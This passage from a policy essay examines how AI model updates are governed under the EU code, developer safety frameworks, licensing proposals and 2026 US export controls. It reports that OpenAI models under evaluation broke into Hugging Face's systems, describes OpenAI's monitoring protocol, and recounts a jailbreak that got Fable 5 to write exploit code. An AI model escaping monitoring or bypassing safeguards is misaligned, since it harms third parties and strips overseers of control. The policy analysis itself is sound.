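Earlier drafts described the lighter route in terms of models derived from other models. The Future Society cited a process for safely derived models, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) refers to "safe originator models." In *EU AI Act*, a comment on that draft, the model-hosting company Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models.

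The final text replaced the originator model with a reference model, which the new model does not have to be derived from. A developer can therefore compare two models from separate pre-training runs, or use another company's model as the reference if it knows enough about that model. This makes the route available to more models, but it also makes the comparison harder, because two models with separate training histories may differ in ways that a few benchmarks miss.

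The wider clause lets a developer do less for a model that trails one it has already assessed, which helps explain the route's purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the clause as one of the provisions that keep the code focused on the frontier. The experts who drafted the chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

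The route was designed for trailing models and fits upgrades poorly. Developers usually want an update to be more capable, but a clear gain in general ability can disqualify it even if the model is no better at anything dangerous. The average gains that The Future Society found on science and mathematics benchmarks would be hard to call minor. The route therefore suits safety fine-tunes, cheaper versions and small fixes better than the updates that developers advertise most.

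CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the chapter went well beyond the industry's existing practice. It particularly valued the requirement to define acceptable risk beforehand, but criticized how little the developer must publish. Even if a model poses more risk than others on the market, the developer must publish a summary only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

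CSET also reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support for the code, while Meta had said it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Commission spent the first year helping signatories comply and began full enforcement only on August 2, 2026. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how developers have used the lighter route since then, because developers explain their reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report protected by EU confidentiality rules. They do not have to publish even a summary of that reasoning.

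## Developers' safety frameworks as envelopes they issue to themselves

The European code lets a developer judge whether an update is material, but the AI Office can question that judgment. A safety framework leaves the same decision to the developer, with fewer people able to question it. In the framework, the developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, commits to testing for them at certain points, and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. An update that triggers neither the tests nor the stronger safeguards goes out without a new full assessment. The framework works much like a change envelope, except that the company making the updates also writes the envelope and decides whether each update fits.

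Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of all its released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automating research. For any other release, the risk analysis can wait until the next Risk Report. Until then, the public has the system card, in which Anthropic describes the new model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

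A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered it.

Between reports, Anthropic can also change the safeguards it described. It reports noteworthy changes afterwards, generally in the next Risk Report, and should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. A device manufacturer that departed from its FDA plan this way would probably need a new submission.

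Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

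### Five triggers compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. The table gives a central phrase from each of five frameworks. Anthropic's comes from its July 2026 text, and the others are as METR quoted them. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic has issued five new versions since the one METR used.

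| Developer | Framework | Operative phrase | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | "significantly more capable" | A separate public analysis of the model's risks |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | "reach a High capability threshold" | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Stronger security and limits on deployment |
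| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | "reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated" | Meta stops development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | The phrase leaves this to xAI |

Only Anthropic's phrase concerns when to analyze a model again. The phrases from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta concern what the developer does once it knows a model is dangerous, and it can learn that only by testing the update. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also address when or how often to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The nine include the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI's.

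According to METR, xAI relies on benchmark scores more heavily than most developers, which should bring its framework closer to having acceptance criteria. However, the phrase "may utilize" is a weak commitment. METR does list xAI among the developers with conditions for halting a deployment.

The same update can matter under one framework but not another, because the frameworks cover different dangers. If post-training made a model much more persuasive, Google DeepMind would have to consider its threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's framework has no such category. A large gain in the ability to do AI research matters under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not under Meta's, which covers only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds, none of them specifically for cyberattack.

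Developers also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed as models improve. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which suggests the answer could change when a rival releases something equally capable. If the baseline moves, a more dangerous update might stay below the threshold because other models have become more dangerous too.

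### Why developers want to decide

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their models better than anyone else. They have the weights, the training data, the failed experiments and the records of how their own staff use the model. An outside reviewer sees only what the developer provides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers only that section, but it draws on a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. A regulator would need similar access to every developer, and staff who could interpret the material.

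Developers also argue that fixed rules become outdated quickly. In announcing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A list of tests written in 2023 would miss much of what makes a current model dangerous.

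In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to the policy's changelog, the company's most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. This is a problem for pre-authorized envelopes, since a regulator would presumably take longer than a board to approve such tests.

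A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that the policy now defined almost nothing in advance, not the tests, the safeguards or the response to a bad result. Employees, the commenter said, would design the tests as they went and send the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release. The commenter has a point, because a developer could be free to replace an outdated test and still have to set the new test and its passing score before seeing the results.

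### The fourfold trigger

Anthropic is the developer mentioned earlier that once used a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger. Effective compute is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Suppose it had fully assessed one model, then trained another with 2.5 times the computing power and methods 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute would be 3.75 times as high, just short of the fourfold threshold. If the methods were 1.7 times as efficient, it would be 4.25 times as high, and the new model would need a comprehensive assessment.

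The six-month limit covered post-training improvements that the compute figure would miss. It would also often have come before the fourfold compute threshold. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold rise in effective compute per year to illustrate normal progress. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If progress doubled as the policy defines it, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold rise would take less than four months.

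The limit was originally three months. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, which it listed among several lapses that it judged to pose minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had rushed its teams and lowered the quality of their tests. This may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline that it had set for itself and missed.

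Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic explained the rewrite as a whole and did not single out the compute trigger. It blamed a combination of ambiguous capability thresholds, a political climate opposed to regulation, and safeguards that it might be unable to put in place alone. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

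Anthropic cited a security standard intended to stop the most capable state hackers as an example of a safeguard that a single company might not be able to achieve. The research organization RAND considers this standard impossible to meet at present.

These are good reasons to reconsider what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but weak reasons to drop a schedule for testing. Anthropic could calculate a rise in effective compute without knowing whether a biology test meant anything. Effective compute was a crude measure of danger, but an employee or auditor with Anthropic's private figures could have checked the calculation, even though outsiders without them could not. Two well-informed people can easily disagree about whether a model is "significantly" more capable. Risk Reports must still be no more than six months apart, so small updates cannot accumulate indefinitely without a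 public analysis.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Because Anthropic's trigger compares each release with models it has already analyzed, a developer can justify a modest release by pointing to an earlier model. Anthropic was already making such comparisons before version 3. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. When it released Opus 4.5, it therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold.

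Opus 4.5 thus played a role similar to that of a reference model in the European code. Under this promise, a later release needed a sabotage report only if it clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Anthropic could decide for itself what counted as clearly exceeding it, whereas the European code specifies how to make the comparison.

The practice continues in the Risk Reports, where Anthropic can assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The chapter on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2, and covers Anthropic's other models in about a page. This is sensible if the other models are weaker versions of those two, since repeating dozens of pages for each would add little.

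An error in the main assessment carries over to every model that relies on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. The same doubt would apply to a later model judged similar to one of them.

In November, Anthropic gave different answers about whether one model and the company as a whole had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true.

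The difference could matter because some of Anthropic's duties depend on what it concludes about a particular model. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Read literally, the policy might not require that review after a finding about the company's overall progress if Anthropic kept concluding that no individual model had crossed the threshold.

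### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

Most of these rules concern releases, but OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 happened before release. In July, models it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been monitoring the uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which a model had tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. On August 7, OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

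On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards on them. It had also tightened the isolation of software environments where models run code.

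The new monitoring rules are more specific than anything in the table of triggers. They apply to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

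This resembles the rollback trigger in a change envelope, applied to training instead of release. OpenAI adopted it within weeks of the break-in, much faster than most regulators could have written a rule. But the company wrote the rule after the damage, and nobody outside it had to approve the terms for resuming training.

OpenAI promised at the same time to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but does not appear to have published a new version yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, still linked to the April 2025 version.

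In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but the model does not exist before its training run, so a safety case for training has to rest on how well the developer can contain and monitor the model, and on evidence from smaller runs. Smaller runs are an uncertain guide because a large run is meant to produce abilities that the smaller ones did not. A useful safety case for training would therefore need conditions for stopping partway through, such as a hacking score above a stated limit.

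OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

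### The issuer can widen its own envelope

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, but it had loosened them the year before. In April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may do so only if overall risk does not increase.

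Anthropic's pledge to pause is the most prominent example. Its October 2024 policy maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let Anthropic deploy a model if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. These requirements applied regardless of what competitors did.

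Version 3 made it matter a great deal. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
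- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model before its safeguards are ready, and a rival with poor safeguards is two months behind. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the new one, neither commitment applies, because a competitor will soon have such a model and that competitor's safeguards are weak. Anthropic would also be most tempted to release the model in this situation.

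Anthropic replies that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says in its current policy that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, and Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when no commitment requires it.

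Some critics thought they had been promised more. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organization GovAI, was more sympathetic. It concluded that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It added that whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies respond.

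GovAI is probably right that dropping a promise is better than maintaining a false one. Anthropic's argument about competition explains why it changed the rule, but critics also object that it could do so on its own authority. A device manufacturer that wants a wider plan generally has to ask FDA. At Anthropic, the company's own board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

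A developer does not always revise its rules to escape them, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic redefined the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it made clear that a large contribution from AI would not count if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold. Earlier that month, it had warned in a filing that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration in the pace of progress until after it happened. A developer can therefore miss the moment when its threshold should apply, even if it is not trying to avoid it.

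California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it, though they still choose the thresholds. Both companies keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A developer can probably withdraw voluntary commitments like these without breaking the law.

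Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties ultimately determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic therefore does not defend self-certification as a permanent arrangement. The policy adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so each release would not need a new one. This comes close to a change envelope that someone other than the developer approves.

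## Approval by government: how licensing and pre-release review treat updates

A safety framework binds a developer only until the developer rewrites it. Supporters of licensing would instead require companies to get a government agency's permission before releasing a frontier model. Much then depends on whether the developer needs a new license for the next update, has to notify the agency, or is free to go ahead.

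### The case for asking first

Supporters' first argument for premarket review is about who bears the burden of proof. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, points out that such review requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe. Without it, the public or an enforcement agency has to show that the product did harm, often too late to repair the damage.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues apply this argument to the most capable models. They expect self-regulation to be inadequate, and an authority that can only punish violations acts after they occur. Licensing lets the government act beforehand, as it already does with air travel, power generation, drugs and banking. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, and they warn that applying it to the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

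A license to release a model could still come too late, because someone might steal the model first and developers often use their models internally before release. The paper therefore suggests licensing development as well, and compares this to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since a release license would not yet have applied to OpenAI's models.

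The same reasoning applies to updates, since post-training can make an approved model dangerous. But if every update needed approval, each developer would send the agency nearly two applications a month, going by The Future Society's count of changelogs.

### Updates to a licensed model

Under the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a developer would need a license to "widely deploy a new frontier AI model" and would have to keep meeting safety standards to retain the license. The paper does not specify when an updated model counts as new, but its proposed standards do cover updates. The developer would repeat a lightweight risk assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and before any large update. If the assessment showed a different level of risk, the developer would promptly change the restrictions on the model's use. The developer would also need to be able to roll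 the model back at short notice.

Two of the paper's examples show how this might work. One is an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person does but produces no new insights. The paper puts it in a category for models with no known severe risk but a lot of uncertainty, which need careful monitoring. The other assistant can help create new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine's protection. Its developer might have to verify customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning. If an update gave the literature assistant the vaccine assistant's abilities, the reassessment should reveal the change, and the stricter rules would then apply.

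However, only a "large" update calls for this reassessment, and a footnote says the term needs a more precise definition. The developer would therefore have much the same discretion in interpreting "large" as it has with "materially" in the European code. The paper also recommends that outside experts be able to assess proposed changes quickly, before the developer makes them, and publish their results or send them to a regulator. The proposal does not require a new license or regulatory approval for the update.

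According to another footnote, a government could license either the activity or the company. The choice matters for updates because an agency that licenses a particular model has to decide when the model has changed too much for the license to cover it. If the agency licenses the company instead, an update may need no new permission as long as the company keeps up the required testing. That would resemble a safety framework, except that the agency could take the license away.

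The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 leans toward licensing companies. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework has no provision requiring a new license or a notice when a company changes a model. Companies would have to register information about their models, but the senators left open whether Congress would require them to register updates too.

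The two senators later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for government-supervised testing before deployment or face penalties. The testing would cover weaponization and loss of control. This kind of duty applies to an update only if the law treats releasing the update as another deployment.

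*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, calls for specific criteria to determine which systems need a license. The oversight body would adjust the thresholds over time, so a model could come to need a license even if its developer had not changed it.

The Center for AI Policy's draft bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), combines permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. In a letter to *Reason* magazine, the center stressed that the bill exempts benign systems such as weather forecasting models. An exemption based on a system's purpose is of little help to the developer of a general-purpose model, who needs to know which changes are harmless.

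Other proposals draw on FDA regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines what regulators of foundation models could learn from the agency's regulation of the life sciences. A government that copied FDA's premarket approval could also copy its predetermined change control plans. But the AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, whose safety and effectiveness are easiest to check. It sees potentially intractable problems in applying the approach to foundation models.

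Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term approval regulation for rules that require a minimum of experiments and make a license depend at least partly on them. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, some harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, risks may spread between places, and many parties help build and run a model. Updates make these problems worse, because the agency has to decide whether experiments on the old version still count and, if a customer made the change, whose license it affects. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and lessons from other AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

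*Frontier AI Regulation* treats licensing mainly as a safety issue, but in the United States it may also raise free speech issues. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-like approval process for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. That objection would probably be strongest against requiring approval for system prompt edits, since some of them change only what the model says. The essay proposes that the government support voluntary testing instead. The United States adopted this approach in June 2026, at least formally.

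### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are "covered frontier models." A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days (TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*).

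Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

The order has no rule for updates to released models. A developer could treat a heavily retrained version as another model under development and ask about it, but the order does not direct developers to do so. An update could push a model over the threshold, which depends on measured capability, but the developer may not know how close its model is because the benchmarks are classified. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so an update that made a model more useful for building biological weapons would not count toward the threshold.

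Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the classified designation gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. It could therefore start reviewing updates unannounced. Ropes & Gray (2026), another firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery behind it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause against licensing does not address export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed export controls on two models.

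### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

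The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so it considered the bypass minor. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat the test on other companies' models.

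Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but Anthropic does not say how much more often. The specimen envelope described earlier caps extra refusals of legitimate questions, so under it that figure would help determine whether a developer could release an update.

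Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had weighed the risk that the models would be diverted and judged the safeguards appropriate. His letter also said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but gave no details. In the same letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

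The new classifier almost certainly helped restore access to Fable 5, because it addressed the technique that had prompted the controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* also reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic had added safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

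It is harder to tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to models, computing power for testing, and staff for joint research. Still, the government treated a change to the safeguards as relevant to whether people could use the model, although Anthropic reported no change to the model itself. By the same logic, weakening a classifier could be a reason to restrict a model again.

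Two of Anthropic's promises concern later changes. If a model will "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. When it builds new safeguards in response to a significant jailbreak, it will share them for independent testing, but it does not promise to wait for the results before using the safeguards. A routine update, such as a new tool or a modest post-training run, would usually fall under neither promise. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary promises are more specific about updates than the executive order.

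Anthropic also complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting one that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone can find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain. An agency could use such scores to decide whether a flaw justifies withdrawing a model or requires only a better safeguard.

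### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI describing these users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them "government-approved partners," which implies more official control. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

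The government intervened even though the version number, 5.6, makes the model look like a revision of an existing line. A developer therefore cannot count on a minor version number to keep a release out of review.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes it as a framework for evaluating new AI models. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies, and that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

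The framework's text was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish review results or disclose who took part. OpenAI did disclose that it had submitted Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive."

None of these accounts mentions a rule for updates. If the framework follows the practice in June, a developer can expect the government to take an interest in a major release, and perhaps in a safeguard repaired after a known bypass. The developer would have to guess how the government would treat other updates.

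### Is the scheme voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration has created the equivalent of a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do. The administration's order, however, makes participation voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

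The administration is right that the text of the order does not require any developer to submit a model. The clause against licensing limits only what its own section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls without contradicting the order's wording.

But the think tank better describes what happened in June. Anthropic's general-use model was unavailable for 19 days and returned after officials approved it, to use Lutnick's word. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI gave up an open launch at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news." The think tank infers that OpenAI had noticed how Anthropic was treated. That is plausible, though the evidence is limited to two releases.

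It is harder to show that any of this was unlawful. The June 12 directive was an export control, which the Commerce Department already had the power to impose. A court would have to decide whether that power extends to models used over the internet. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its objection to the lack of statutory authority is stronger against a permanent system in which officials decide when each company may release its models.

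Customers may also make the review hard to refuse. Trevor Horwitz, an information security executive, told TechTarget that participation can become an unofficial requirement. If buyers came to expect a government review of each major version, developers might seek one for their larger updates too.

The secrecy is a particular problem for updates because, without published rules, a cautious developer may ask permission for changes that hardly matter and a bolder one may call a serious change routine. Anthropic's commitment on "releases" could cover each new version of Fable 5, or something much narrower. A&O Shearman, a law firm, adds that the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive a model early.

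Secret rules also make favoritism harder to detect. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 that narrow political interests could abuse the power to constrain releases. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. An official could do the same less noticeably by delaying one company's updates.

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments. In a June statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early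 attempts to address some of these problems. If the power covered models already on sale, the government could use it against an updated version without first defining an update. But it would be acting after the release, whereas licensing is supposed to stop a dangerous model beforehand.

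## The objection that a general-purpose model has no fixed intended use

An official who reviews an update, whether for a license or under an envelope, has to know what would count as making the model worse. Device regulators get the answer from the intended use. Skeptics argue that general-purpose models offer no such answer:

1. FDA lets a manufacturer plan only those changes that keep a device within its authorized intended use.
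2. The intended use determines who the users are, which errors matter, what data to test on, and what it means for a new version to be no worse than the old one.
3. A general-purpose model has no intended use of this kind.
4. Therefore nothing determines what an update to the model must preserve, and nobody can write acceptance criteria for it.

FDA's practice supports the first premise. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a talk to FDA's advisers, Paulsen (2024) listed the conditions for including a change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), one of which is that the change stays within the device's intended use.

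A product's intended use legally depends on the intent of whoever is responsible for its label. According to the FDA staff briefing for the same meeting, evidence of that intent includes the company's claims and how it designs and distributes the product. If FDA has authorized a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the company's knowledge that customers use it for something else does not by itself establish a new intended use. A chat model has no such status, so its developer's knowledge that people ask it about chest pain could count as evidence of a medical use. Even so, a regulator could not determine from that medical use what an update must preserve for programmers or lawyers.

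### A scan reader and a chat model

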